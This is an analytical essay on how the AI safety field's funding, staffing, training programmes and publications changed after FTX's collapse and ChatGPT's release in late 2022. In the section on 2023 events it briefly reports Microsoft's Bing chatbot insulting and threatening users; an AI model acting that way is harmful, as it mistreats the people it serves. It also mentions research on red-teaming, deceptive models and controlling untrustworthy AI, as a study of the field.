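Adding up the columns would be misleading because the rows measure different things. The Long-Term Future Fund's announcements and payments are close: it recommended $13.0 million in grants between January 2022 and April 2023 and paid out $12.16 million, according to its payout report. The UK taskforce's announcements and payments may be years apart.

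The timing of Open Philanthropy's multi-year grants matters most. In 2021 it gave $11 million to cover five years at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley. Three grants made up more than half of its $73 million in 2022: $14.5 million to a group of alignment projects on modern AI systems, $13.3 million to MIT for research on trends in AI, and $10.7 million to Redwood Research. If each of these three paid for three years of work, Open Philanthropy financed about $47 million of work in 2022 and $59 million in 2023. The three-year period is only an assumption, and spreading out the large grants of 2023 in the same way would lower the second figure. But an ordinary assumption about grant length is enough to turn a 37% fall into a modest rise.

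If recipients kept only half of the Future Fund's $32 million, philanthropic grants fell by about a fifth between the two years rather than by 31%. Also spreading Open Philanthropy's largest grants over time would remove the fall.

Some errors make the totals too low, because Open Philanthropy publishes some grants late and others not at all. Readers of *Historical EA funding data 2025 update* (2025) found that Open Philanthropy's database might lack as much as half of its 2025 spending on catastrophic risks. The published total for 2023 may also be incomplete, though there was more time to add grants before McAleese's update in January 2025.

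Large gifts can also sit unspent for years. In 2021 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, received cryptocurrency worth $665 million on paper, many times what the Future Fund gave to AI safety. McAleese left it out of his yearly totals. One of his readers thought the institute would spend well under $30 million in 2024.

### Who had less and who had more

People at the edge of the field, such as students, independent researchers and people changing careers, lost the most. The regrantors were gone, the Long-Term Future Fund had a third less to give across its causes, and the new small funds each drew hundreds of applicants. Founders of new organisations also had a harder year, because Cotra had little time to spend on them and Open Philanthropy set a higher standard for such grants.

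Spending on building the wider effective altruism movement, including career advice, training and student groups, also fell sharply, from $193 million in 2022 to $117 million in 2023, excluding FTX. It had been $109 million in 2021. Much of this spending had nothing to do with AI, but some of it went to programmes that brought people into AI safety. Open Philanthropy's own grants for movement building focused on catastrophic risks tripled in 2022, then fell in 2023 to about twice their 2021 level.

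Not all AI safety programmes were limited by money. SERI MATS, which trains new AI safety researchers, accepted about 60 of its 460 applicants for the summer of 2023. McAleese noted that the programme cost less than $1 million, which the field could surely afford, and guessed that it lacked experienced researchers to act as mentors.

Funding for established research groups mostly held steady. The Center for AI Safety received another $4 million from Open Philanthropy in April 2023, and Epoch, which studies trends in AI, received $6.9 million. Several others gained from Tallinn's larger budget. These groups had track records that busy grantmakers could check quickly, and some were still spending multi-year grants from before the collapse.

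Companies and governments had more money and spent it mainly on hiring staff. An experienced researcher who lost a grant in 2022 might find a better-paid job on a company's safety team a year later, but a student who had hoped for $10,000 to try out the subject for a summer usually could not get such a job.

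## What did ChatGPT's release change?

ChatGPT's release increased public attention to AI more than it advanced AI's abilities. People who credit AI progress with the AI safety field's growth in 2023 usually have ChatGPT in mind. But if ChatGPT added little new ability, the growth must have come from public attention, the stronger models that followed in 2023, the field's own campaigns, or an earlier cause. The difference matters to donors because they can fund campaigns but have little influence over when the next strong model arrives.

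### An ability that already existed

In May 2020, OpenAI introduced GPT-3, a large language model, which is a program trained on a huge amount of text to predict the next word. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) reported that GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers set by training), ten times as many as any earlier model of its type. Until then, developers had usually needed thousands of examples to prepare a model for one task. OpenAI's researchers tested GPT-3 without retraining it for each task, giving it only an instruction and perhaps a few examples. Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI and later a founder of Anthropic, called this "few-shot" learning a new capability that had emerged from making the model larger. Human evaluators had trouble telling GPT-3's news articles from articles by people, though it still did badly on some standard tests.

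GPT-3 was a capability shock, but few people outside the industry used it directly. OpenAI sold access through an application programming interface (API) that let developers connect the model to their own products. OpenAI reported in *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021) that more than 300 applications were using the model and that it produced 4.5 billion words a day. Most people who read that text saw it in someone else's search tool or writing aid. The press covered GPT-3 widely, but it took about two years to gain a million users, according to Thompson's *GPT-3.5 + ChatGPT* (2022). People in AI safety did notice, and the *Timeline of AI safety* records that GPT-3 led to more discussion of the risks.

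OpenAI kept improving the model without attracting much more attention. In January 2022 it released InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. Heaven (2023) interviewed four of the people who made ChatGPT for *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, said that the models' raw abilities did not differ much on standard benchmarks, but that ChatGPT was "more accessible and usable". Jan Leike, who led the alignment team, said that developers had had the same basic models through the API for almost a year.

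Usability is arguably an ability too. Benchmarks do not measure how well a model guesses what an ordinary person wants, and Schulman thought ChatGPT did this more readily than its predecessors. Liam Fedus, who also worked on it, said that the conversational training data had made a big difference. Someone who could get nothing useful out of GPT-3 and then got a good cover letter out of ChatGPT had seen something new. But this was a small step compared with GPT-3, and people who knew the earlier models were hard to impress. "None of us were that enamored by it," OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told Forbes, as Willison (2025) recalled. OpenAI had shelved the chatbot that autumn to work on specialised assistants, and changed its mind only in November.

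ChatGPT's reception probably differed from InstructGPT's mostly because ChatGPT had a chat window, was free and let anyone sign up. This is an inference, because OpenAI did not run the comparison, and Leike told Heaven that his team did not understand why ChatGPT had gone viral.

### How many people noticed

OpenAI's staff expected a small audience. According to The Verge (2024), Schulman made the final decision to launch two weeks before the release, and about 10% of the early testers had been using the chatbot every day. Willison (2023) quotes a report in The Atlantic that staff bet on how many users it would have in the first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. ChatGPT had a million users within five days, and some employees in safety roles had not realised it was out.

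ITIF (2023), a technology policy think tank, estimated that ChatGPT had 57 million users by the end of December. The investment bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users in January, a level that took TikTok about nine months to reach and Instagram about two and a half years. UBS used data from the web analytics firm Similarweb (Hu, 2023, *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base*), so its figure is an outside estimate. Even if the true number were half as large, ChatGPT would still have gained users far faster than GPT-3 did.

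News coverage of AI also rose quickly after the launch. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) collected articles on AI from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, covering the six months before the launch and the six months after it. The monthly average rose from 132 articles to 842, and Google searches for AI rose at the same time. The articles were found through Google, which may favour recent pages, so the true increase could be smaller. *Mapping ChatGPT in Mainstream Media to Unravel Jobs and Diversity Challenges* (2023) also shows coverage growing over several months, from 748 headlines in December to 2,716 in February.

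Journalists also wrote about AI differently. Ryazanov and colleagues had two people separately classify 400 sentences containing language about danger or risk, 200 from before the launch and 200 from after it. AI was the source of the danger in about a third of the earlier sentences and about two-thirds of the later ones. Because this is a share of sentences, a surplus of recent articles would affect it less than it would affect the raw count.

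The new worry was largely about particular misuses, such as fraud, abuse and cheating in exams, which had little to do with the AI safety field's concerns. References to broad or unspecified threats from AI roughly doubled, and some of these presumably concerned the loss of human control or human extinction. Still, readers who became worried about email scams in early 2023 were not yet likely to join the AI safety field.

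Public opinion shifted later than news coverage did. Pew Research Center's *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life* reports that 52% of US adults were more concerned than excited about AI in August 2023, up from 38% in December 2022. ChatGPT was already out by the December survey, so the rise came months after the launch. Over the same period, the share who had heard a lot about AI rose by only 7 points, to 33%.

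Greater awareness cannot explain the rise in concern. In both surveys, people who had heard a lot about AI were less worried than people who had heard a little, so concern would have fallen slightly if people had only gone from hearing a little to hearing a lot. Instead, it rose by 16 points among those who had heard a lot and by 19 points among those who had heard a little. By August, people were either hearing different things about AI or judging the same things differently.

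### What else happened in 2023

Comparing all of 2022 with all of 2023 combines the effects of ChatGPT's release with those of a stronger model, two public campaigns and a diplomatic summit. The table lists six events, with the main source of each and what else contributed to it.

| Event | Date in 2023 | Main source | Also contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's Bing chatbot | February | Attention | A newer OpenAI model |
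| GPT-4 | 14 March | New capability | ChatGPT's ready-made audience |
| Pause letter | Late March | The field's campaigning | GPT-4 and the race between companies |
| Hinton leaves Google | Early May | New capability | Press interest in AI |
| Statement on extinction risk | May | The field's campaigning | Attention, and Hinton's signature |
| Bletchley summit | November | Attention from governments | GPT-4 and the field's campaigning |

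Microsoft relaunched its Bing search engine with an OpenAI chatbot in early February. ChatGPT had shown how many people wanted such a product, and Microsoft and Google raced to offer one. In a review of online AI safety discussion from the spring of 2023, Rethink Priorities noted that Google was "recalibrating" the risk it would accept when releasing AI systems. Bing's chatbot insulted and threatened some users, telling one, "you are an enemy of mine and of Bing". Microsoft then limited conversations to five turns. The episode gave newspapers examples of a company failing to control its system, and it probably would not have happened that month without ChatGPT's success.

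GPT-4 has a much weaker link to the ChatGPT launch. OpenAI confirmed to Heaven that Bing ran on one of its next-generation models, so it must have been developing that generation before it knew how popular ChatGPT would be. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored in about the top 10% on a simulated bar exam, the test for US lawyers, while the earlier model had scored in the bottom 10%. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025) summarises a reanalysis by Martinez that put GPT-4 at only the 68th percentile of people who sat the exam in July and the 45th percentile of those who qualified as lawyers. Even by these lower estimates, GPT-4 was a large improvement on the earlier model.

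GPT-4's release on 14 March 2023 began a separate capability shock. Someone who thinks AI progress drives the field could reasonably point to GPT-4 instead of ChatGPT. This would be a better argument, but it would not rest on the coincidence of November 2022, because GPT-4 came four months after FTX failed.

The Future of Life Institute published its open letter later in March, asking companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. According to its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023), the institute's staff wrote the letter in consultation with the AI scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI nonprofits. Other signatories first heard of it when the institute asked them to sign. By 31 March, the signatories included more than 1,500 professors. Some people's names had appeared without their consent, and the institute had to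 check the list.

The open letter was a campaign by the field itself, but the campaigners timed it in response to the new models. They objected to developments in "recent months" (letter reposted in *FLI open letter*, Stein-Perlman 2023) and set their threshold at a model two weeks old. Scientists had also signed an open letter on AI in 2015, but ChatGPT had made the audience far larger.

Geoffrey Hinton had no such campaign behind him. He was a pioneer of neural networks, the technology underlying these models, and had won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. At the start of May he announced that he had left Google. Fortune (2023) reported that he wanted to warn the public about the serious risks of models like GPT-4. Two days later, Fortune (2023) quoted an interview in which he said he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether machines would become more intelligent than people,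 and that he now thought they were very close to doing so. His reasons concerned what the models could do, so capability is the better label for his departure. The press might have paid much less attention to a retiring researcher's warning a year earlier.

Later that month the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and industry leaders signed it, including Hinton, Bengio and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026). In its review of the year, the Center for AI Safety (2023) wrote that the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had responded to the statement directly and that the president of the European Commission had quoted it in full in her annual address. It concluded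 that the statement had significantly affected the thinking of leaders in the US and the UK. The organisation was judging its own campaign, and the politicians' public replies do not prove that they changed their minds. But the replies do show that officials were now discussing extinction, which most news coverage of ChatGPT had barely mentioned.

The UK hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and 28 countries, including the US and China, signed its declaration. All the earlier events contributed to the summit, so nobody can say precisely how much each one mattered. The Center for AI Safety helped plan the scientific part. According to GZERO Media's *2023* (2023), the investor Ian Hogarth, who had signed the pause letter, was by then leading the UK's AI task force. The summit would have been hard to arrange without attention from heads of government, and the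 field's campaigners contributed a good deal to its focus on severe risks.

### Four routes from the shock to growth

A surge of attention enlarges a field only if somebody responds by applying for a job, creating one or paying for one. The events of 2022 and 2023 could have enlarged AI safety in four ways, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

More people wanted to enter AI safety after ChatGPT's release. Rethink Priorities found several accounts by people who had known about AI progress for years but felt it "at a gut level" only after using ChatGPT. Some then expected very powerful AI sooner than before. Such people might well change career, though these accounts came from specialist forums, whose users were already interested in the subject. The Center for AI Safety's figures for 2023 also show demand to enter the field. In February it began to offer free computing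 power to safety researchers, and by November about 200 people had used it on 63 projects. About 100 people took its introductory course, and roughly 300 researchers came to each of two social events at major AI conferences.

These numbers have no matching figure from 2022, and some of the increase may come from a greater supply of programs and services. The computing service was new, and the center had written the course curriculum in the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT existed. Grant application counts are even harder to interpret, because researchers who had lost FTX money were also applying. ChatGPT plausibly made more people want to enter the field, but these figures alone cannot prove it.

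**Governments seeking advice.** The UK announced its £100 million taskforce on 24 April 2023, six weeks after GPT-4's release and about a month after the pause letter. Hinton's departure from Google and the Center for AI Safety's statement came later, so neither can have caused that decision. In the US, President Biden obtained voluntary safety commitments from the leading companies in July and issued an executive order on AI in October. By the end of the year the Center for AI Safety was advising the UK taskforce and the US State Department.

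Governments were already working on AI before ChatGPT. The US imposed extensive restrictions on exports of advanced chips to China on 7 October 2022, and the European Union had spent years debating its AI Act. But the export controls concerned rivalry with China, and officials did not need alignment researchers to write them. In 2023 officials wanted people who could explain how an advanced model might cause a catastrophe, and there were only a few hundred of them. The UK and the US both set up AI safety institutes, which created jobs that had not existed in 2022. This is strong evidence that governments wanted the field's help. It is less clear why they wanted it, since the UK acted only after ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the pause letter had all appeared.

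**Companies needed safer products.** Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy at OpenAI, told Heaven in March 2023 that ChatGPT's popularity had made issues the company already knew about "bubble up and become critical". OpenAI had updated the model several times since November and was using adversarial training, in which one chatbot tries to trick another into misbehaving and the successful tricks become training data. In February, Microsoft had responded to similar pressure more crudely, by limiting conversations to five turns.

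ChatGPT's release gave companies more reason to work on safety, but much of this work was product safety. Stopping a chatbot from insulting customers protects a company's reputation, but may do nothing to prevent a future system from deceiving its developers. Rethink Priorities pointed to three writers who feared that people would confuse the two kinds of safety. The methods do overlap. Redwood Research had used adversarial training for safety research before the release, and Leike's alignment team helped to tune and test ChatGPT. Some of the new commercial work may therefore have trained people for the field. Competition also pushed companies such as Google to release models sooner. ChatGPT's release may have enlarged the field, but there is no reliable count of how many safety researchers companies hired in response.

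The clearest dated case of a donor changing priorities is Holden Karnofsky, who took leave from Open Philanthropy in early 2023 to work on AI safety standards. Rethink Priorities attributed the decision partly to his feeling that world-transforming AI might arrive soon. However, he had been concerned about AI for years, and his leave redirected his own time rather than Open Philanthropy's money. In the short run, it also left Open Philanthropy with one fewer senior decision-maker while it was short of grantmakers.

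The Long-Term Future Fund's shift towards AI safety in 2023 could have happened because its managers had become more worried about AI, or because the fund was short of money and cut its other causes first. Jaan Tallinn's much larger gifts in 2023 are just as ambiguous. He had supported AI safety since long before GPT-3, and he had an obvious reason to give more once FTX's money was gone.

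## How much did the field grow in 2023?

The AI safety field kept growing in 2023, though less dramatically than people sometimes assume. About as many organisations opened as in 2022, with fewer in technical research and more in policy and advocacy. The best-known training programme had about seven applicants for each place and lacked the money to add more. Applications, papers and new organisations rose much faster in 2024.

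Nobody measured the field's size at both the start and the end of 2023, so estimates of its growth in that year alone are indirect. The most quoted growth rates provide almost no information about that year.

### Two headcounts, three years apart

Stephen McAleese, who compiled the funding totals, also made the 2022 headcount estimate of about 400 FTEs. In September 2025 he published a second estimate, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, of about 600 FTEs in technical work and 500 in non-technical work, or 1,100 in total. He used Google's Gemini Deep Research to find organisations, then estimated the size of each from its website, LinkedIn and publications.

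The two headcounts imply growth of about 40% a year, with 26% for technical work and 71% for non-technical work. The non-technical rate is far too high, because McAleese changed what he counted. In 2022 readers persuaded him to cut his figure for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a research centre in Cambridge, to four people, but in 2025 he listed it at 25. A researcher there replied that perhaps a quarter of its work concerned the risks of very powerful AI, which would make the figure about six. Organisations that already existed at the end of 2022 employ 294 of the 489 people in his non-technical table. Some of them did grow, but they can't all have tripled in three years.

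For technical work, the differences between the two headcounts affect the growth estimate in both directions. The new headcount has no row for people outside the field's own organisations, who made up about 80 of the 2022 total, and this makes growth look smaller. The 2022 headcount found 20 technical organisations, while the new list has 39 that already existed by then, and this makes growth look larger. The starting figure was also uncertain. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* accepted 300 technical researchers as plausible "if we're counting generously".

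*MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, a review by the training programme formerly called SERI MATS, put the field at about 500 technical researchers, which is between the two headcounts. That would fit fast growth in 2023 and slower growth afterwards, but the review mentions the number in passing and gives no source for it.

### What the growth curves leave out

McAleese also fitted curves to yearly totals from 2010 to 2025. For technical work, he used an exponential curve, which gave a constant growth rate of 24% a year for organisations and 21% for FTEs. For non-technical work, he fitted a straight line and reported growth of about 30% a year. The exponential rates don't show how much technical work grew in 2023 specifically, because they describe the whole period and a boom or slump in a single year would barely change them.

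A break in 2023 could still show up as yearly totals well above or below the curve, but McAleese didn't have yearly headcounts. He had each organisation's founding year and his estimate of its staff in 2025, and he assumed it had employed that many people every year since it opened. He then added up the staff of all the organisations open in each year. His model therefore gives DeepMind 30 safety researchers in 2010 and Anthropic 40 in 2021, the years they were founded. A reader who was around in 2015 remembered at most 30 people doing this kind of research then, compared with about 50 in the model, and McAleese agreed that the model was too high.

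The model calculates growth in 2023 by counting the 2025 staff of the organisations that opened that year. The rows of the technical table add up to 386 FTEs at the end of 2022 and 522 at the end of 2023, a rise of 35%. Of the 136 additional FTEs, 50 work at the AI Security Institute, which grew out of the UK government's taskforce and had certainly not hired them all by December 2023. The totals would be the same if every older organisation had halved its staff when FTX failed and rebuilt it by 2025.

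Under this method, the field had 680 FTEs at the end of 2022, not 400, and grew by only 17% a year after that. The method probably understates growth because it misses hiring by organisations that already existed, while comparing the two headcounts overstates it. The true average rate from 2022 to 2025 is likely between 17% and 40% a year, but growth in 2023 may have differed from that average.

The 30% rate for non-technical work is also a problem, because a straight line adds the same number of people each year and so has no constant percentage rate. The 30% seems to be an average from 2010, when the table lists only DeepMind, with 10 non-technical staff. Growth from 10 to 489 in 15 years is 30% a year. Starting from 2014, when the table lists 49 staff, gives 23%.

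McAleese's 2022 model, extended forward, predicted 484 technical FTEs for 2025, and he found 604. The gap doesn't necessarily mean that growth sped up after 2022, because his new list and new assumption about staff also raised his figures for earlier years. His estimate for 2016, long before either shock, went from under 50 to over 100. One reader noticed that the revisions always went up and suggested that the true 2025 figure might be 50% to 100% higher than the published one.

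### Organisations by founding year

The founding years are the useful part of McAleese's tables because they don't depend on guesses about past staff. The table below counts his rows by founding year. The fourth column counts Epoch, the Center for AI Safety and the AI Security Institute once each, since they appear in both of his lists. It also leaves out the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he lists as a new advocacy group in 2024 although it dates from 2000.

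| Year founded | Technical | Non-technical | Different organisations | Their FTEs in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 35 |
| 2021 | 9 | 2 | 11 | 136 |
| 2022 | 14 | 4 | 16 | 163 |
| 2023 | 10 | 7 | 16 | 224 |
| 2024 | 15 | 11 | 25 | 174 |
| 2025, to September | 5 | 2 | 7 | 35 |

Technical foundings fell from 14 in 2022 to 10 in 2023, non-technical foundings rose from 4 to 7, and the number of distinct organisations founded stayed at 16. At McAleese's fitted growth rate of 24% a year, the field would have added nine or ten technical organisations in 2023 to the 39 that existed at the end of 2022, and it added ten. The same calculation gives six for 2022, when 14 were founded. By this measure, 2023 was an ordinary year and 2022, when the Future Fund was giving out money, was unusual.

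The numbers are also small enough that chance could explain the differences. If organisations open independently of one another, the difference between two yearly counts has a standard deviation of roughly the square root of their sum. For 14 and 10 that is about 5, which is larger than the difference of 4. For the non-technical counts of 4 and 7, the standard deviation and the difference are both about 3. The jump from 16 to 25 in 2024 is only about one and a half standard deviations.

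The dip in technical foundings also depends on how one dates university groups. Five of the 14 technical entries for 2022 are the research groups of professors Sam Bowman, David Bau, Max Tegmark, Yaodong Yang and Vincent Conitzer. Their dates presumably mark when each group turned to safety, which is a matter of judgment. No professor's group appears for 2023, so without these five the count rises from 9 in 2022 to 10 in 2023.

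Some other dates are doubtful too. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, is the second-largest technical organisation in the 2023 group, with 31 FTEs. It began as a team inside the Alignment Research Center and became independent in 2023. Moving it to 2022 would widen the gap again, to 15 against 9.

The lack of data on closures is a more serious gap. The technical table records three closures, all in 2024, and the non-technical table has no column for them. Other organisations very likely closed too, especially after FTX failed. *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment & safety*, an index of research projects from late 2023, reported that the field had no common knowledge of what people had abandoned or renamed. McAleese's list is probably missing groups that opened on FTX money in 2022 and folded a few months later. If there were many of them, the table understates both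 the number of organisations founded in 2022 and the drop in 2023.

Some active organisations are missing as well. Neither table includes BlueDot Impact, which started in August 2022 and runs introductory courses on AI safety, or Leap Labs, which a MATS graduate had started by mid-2023.

Readers thought McAleese's count missed the most people in universities and in China. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley said the center had about 18 technical FTEs, not the 10 in the table, and that many academics work on safety without belonging to a group with "safety" in its name. He proposed calling the total the number of people at AI safety organisations, which is fair.

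The technical table has only one Chinese group, Yang's at Peking University, so it probably misses some of the fastest growth. *AI safety*, a data page from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), found that English-language safety articles with Chinese authors grew by 365% between 2019 and 2024, compared with 66% for those with American authors. However, ETO defines safety very broadly.

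### Policy staff

McAleese saw growth in policy and advocacy speed up "around 2023". His seven non-technical entries for that year include the UK and US government institutes and two campaign groups, PauseAI and ControlAI. The two institutes have 85 of the 224 FTEs at organisations that opened in 2023, counting their technical staff. Charitable donors didn't have to pay for those jobs. The largest employer among organisations that opened in 2024 is also a public body, the European AI Office, with 50 FTEs.

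Another sign of growth is the number of researchers who list "AI governance" as an interest on Google Scholar. McAleese found 45 in 2022 and more than 300 in 2025. Researchers choose these labels themselves, and this one became more attractive once governments were interested in AI, so some of the 300 were probably already doing similar work under another name. Two counts are also not enough to tell how much of the increase came in 2023.

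### Applicants and places

Training programmes publish figures for each cohort, so their data are better for dating changes. MATS pairs newcomers with experienced researchers for a few months. MATS's *Summer 2022* describes its first full-scale cohort, with 31 fellows and 7 mentors. *MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective* (Rocket, Gil and colleagues, 2023) reports that 69 of 461 applicants were accepted the following summer and 60 went on to the research phase, under 15 mentors. The number of fellows therefore nearly doubled between the two summers, a period that included both shocks.

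After that it levelled off. For the winter of 2023–24 MATS had 429 applicants and took 63. Both reviews describe the programme as short of money, whereas McAleese guessed that it lacked mentors rather than funding. Mentors' time was also a limit, as nearly all of them said that another scholar would have slowed their own projects.

Many former MATS scholars, when asked, said they would have accepted much less than the $40 an hour they were paid. MATS and the charity that paid the scholars then cut the stipend to $30, which made room for about 18 more people in the winter cohort. At the old rate the cohort would have been about 45, a quarter smaller than the summer's. Here the shortage of money did limit growth in 2023, at the point where new researchers enter the field.

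The 2023 applicants don't seem to have been mostly people newly drawn to AI safety by ChatGPT. Most of that summer's scholars came through AI safety and effective altruism networks. The organisers advertised more widely that spring, including on a popular YouTube channel about AI safety, but hadn't seen a massive influx from it while applications were still open.

The influx came in 2024. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* (2026) gives 1,184 completed applications for what must be the summer 2024 cohort, 878 for the following winter and 2,210 for summer 2026. MATS may have counted differently in 2023, but that probably doesn't explain the rise from 461 applications in summer 2023 to 1,184 a year later. Places grew far more slowly. According to *MATS mentor selection*, the programme took 77 scholars in the winter of 2024–25, fewer than it had hoped. MATS later estimated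 that applications were growing by 80% a year, but the number of researchers it could place in work by only 25%.

Many newcomers take an online course before they apply to programmes like MATS, and the best known is AI Safety Fundamentals. Its 2022 alignment course received 450 applications and offered places to 342 people, of whom only 18 already worked on AI safety. By 2024, 123 of the 342 did. The additional 105 people equal about a quarter of McAleese's 2022 headcount, though the organisers counted any work motivated by safety concerns, a looser definition than his.

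The organisers also checked what these people were doing against the plans in their January 2022 applications. Of the 105, 85 had already wanted to work in AI safety, and the course mostly helped them get there sooner. The organisers thought most of the other 20 would not have entered the field without the course. So a good many of those who joined the field around 2023 had decided to do so before FTX failed and ChatGPT launched. They would have been part of baseline growth, the growth expected without either shock.

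The course itself expanded in 2023. At the start of the year BlueDot Impact could launch a course every four or five months. By the end it could launch one every month with the same number of staff, because it had automated most of the administration. It estimated that more than 100 local groups were using its materials. By then over 2,000 people had graduated since 2022. BlueDot later put the total at more than 5,000, but it doesn't break the figures down by year. It did no marketing at the start of 2023, so its growth that year began with word of mouth.

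### Papers

Published research grew fastest. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics, based only on their titles and abstracts. The safety category, which covers work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable AI systems, had 34 papers in 2020, 160 in 2023, 580 in 2024 and 1,282 in 2025. Safety's share of all accepted papers rose from 1.5% in 2023 to 4.0% in 2024, and Silva puts the turning point between those two years.

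A similar count for three of the conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) found 31 safety papers in 2021, 48 in 2022, 101 in 2023 and 370 in 2024. Safety papers roughly doubled in 2023 while accepted papers of all kinds rose by about a third, so safety's share of the total grew. Both counts used DeepSeek models to sort papers into similar categories, so they are a weaker check on each other than two unrelated methods would be.

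Papers appear months after the work they report. The submission deadline for ICLR 2023 was in September 2022, before ChatGPT launched, and the deadline for NeurIPS 2023 was in May 2023. Much of what the conferences published in 2023 therefore started in 2022, and the steep rise in 2024 reflects work from about the middle of 2023 onwards. Research is therefore the part of the field most likely to have sped up during 2023, even though the founding of new technical organisations didn't.

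The subjects of the papers also changed. According to Silva's figures, interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, made up more than half of safety papers in 2020 and about a third in 2025. Research on attacking and constraining language models took its place, including red-teaming, or trying to make a model misbehave. Chatbots gave academics a new target they could attack without a grant from an AI safety donor. Only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers across all six years were mainly about controlling untrustworthy AI, deceptive models, tests for dangerous abilities or biological risks. Many of the others may still help prevent severe harm, but the count also includes papers on stopping rude answers if the model is advanced enough.

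Any such count depends heavily on how safety is defined. Silva compared the results with an earlier classification by Roytburg and Miller, who counted robustness and all work on explaining AI systems as safety. Silva's method classified only 27% of their 1,882 safety papers as safety.

Using a still broader definition that includes subjects such as algorithmic fairness, ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* counted about 45,000 articles from 2018 to 2023 and noted an "especially big jump in 2023". The previous edition, *The state of global AI safety research*, counted about 30,000 from 2017 to 2022. If the two totals are comparable, more than 15,000 articles, a third of the six-year total, came out in 2023 alone. But the share with American authors fell from 40% to 30% between the editions, a bigger drop than shifting the period by one year could plausibly cause, so ETO's underlying data had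 probably changed too. Both editions put safety at about 2% of all AI research. On this broad measure, safety research grew quickly in 2023, but so did AI research in general.

Most of the new papers came from outside the organisations that McAleese counts. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS had a link to a known AI safety organisation, training programme or funder. In 2026 only 150 of 954 did. A university researcher who began studying attacks on chatbots in 2023 would add to the number of papers, but not to McAleese's headcount, his list of new organisations or the cohorts at MATS.

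## Can one coincidence separate two causes?

Patchy data suggest that the AI safety field grew at about its usual pace in 2023 despite losing FTX's money. People who conclude from this that money matters little, or that progress in AI matters most, are splitting one year's growth into parts that nobody observed separately. Writing the split as a sum shows how much of it is guesswork.

### One equation with four unknowns

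Growth in the number of people in the field in 2023 is

G = B + M + C + I

Here G is growth in percent, and B is the baseline, the growth expected had neither shock occurred. M is the number of percentage points the money shock alone would have added or removed, and C is the same for ChatGPT's release. I is the interaction, the combined effect of the two shocks minus the sum of their separate effects.

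Even if a perfect census put growth at 26%, everyone agreed on a baseline of 25%, and the interaction were zero, M and C would only have to add up to 1. Any pair of numbers with that sum would fit the census equally well.

| Effect of the lost money (M) | Effect of ChatGPT (C) | Observed growth | Growth with only the money shock | Growth with only ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1 | 26% | 25% | 26% |
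| −2 | +3 | 26% | 23% | 28% |
| −20 | +21 | 26% | 5% | 46% |

In a field of 400 people, an effect of −2 percentage points means that the field had 8 fewer people because of the lost money, and an effect of −20 means 80 fewer. A donor who replaced all the lost money would have raised growth from 26% to 28% in the first case and to 46% in the second. A better census would not help to choose between these effects, because it would only measure the 26% more exactly.

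Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if enough data would determine its value, and M and C are not identifiable here. Stockton, Kahn and colleagues (2026), in *Interrupted Time Series Analysis of Count Data with Nuisance Interruptions*, faced a milder version of the problem when they studied how Texas's 2021 ban on abortion after about six weeks had changed the number of recorded pregnancies. Covid had also been affecting those numbers since early 2020, but they could allow for it because they had more than a year of data between its start and the ban. They tried 14 possible shapes for the pandemic's effect, including a sudden step and a fading spike, and gave more weight to those that predicted the data from before the ban well. Their method does not cover two events that happen at once, because nobody can then separate their effects.

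FTX filed for bankruptcy 19 days before ChatGPT was released. That gap might be long enough to separate their effects on something that can change in an afternoon, such as visits to a website. Hiring and career changes take months, so for them the two events were effectively simultaneous.

The problem is common in research on social policy, since governments often pass several related laws together. *The Revolution Will Be Hard to Evaluate* (Matthay, Hagan and colleagues, 2021) examined 13 databases of social policies. For 65% of the policies, the other policies in the same database explained more than 90% of the variation across places and times. This overlap multiplied the variance of the estimated effects by a median of 57, which makes a confidence interval about seven and a half times as wide. Those researchers at least had many places to compare, some of which had adopted one policy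 without the other. *Preparing for a future COVID-19 wave*, a similar study of Germany's Covid measures, had data from different states, but no state had started with contact restrictions, so its estimate of their effect was probably biased.

Matthay and colleagues suggest that when policies always arrive together, it may be more useful to study their combined effect. For November 2022, that effect is G − B, or one percentage point in the example above. A donor could use it to predict what would happen if a large funder collapsed in the same month that a hugely popular chatbot came out, but that is unlikely to happen again.

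### Is it a natural experiment at all?

The answer depends on how "natural experiment" is defined. Titiunik (2020), in *Natural Experiments*, found that researchers use the term inconsistently and proposed three conditions: the researcher neither designs nor carries out the assignment, does not know exactly how it works, and can point to an external factor that makes it a matter of chance. Assignment by chance means that each person or group could have ended up with or without the treatment. After the 2002 election, for example, Texas state senators drew slips of paper from a bowl to decide who would serve two years and who four, and Titiunik compared the two groups. The FTX collapse and the ChatGPT launch both affected the whole AI safety field in November 2022, so there is no unaffected group within the field to compare.

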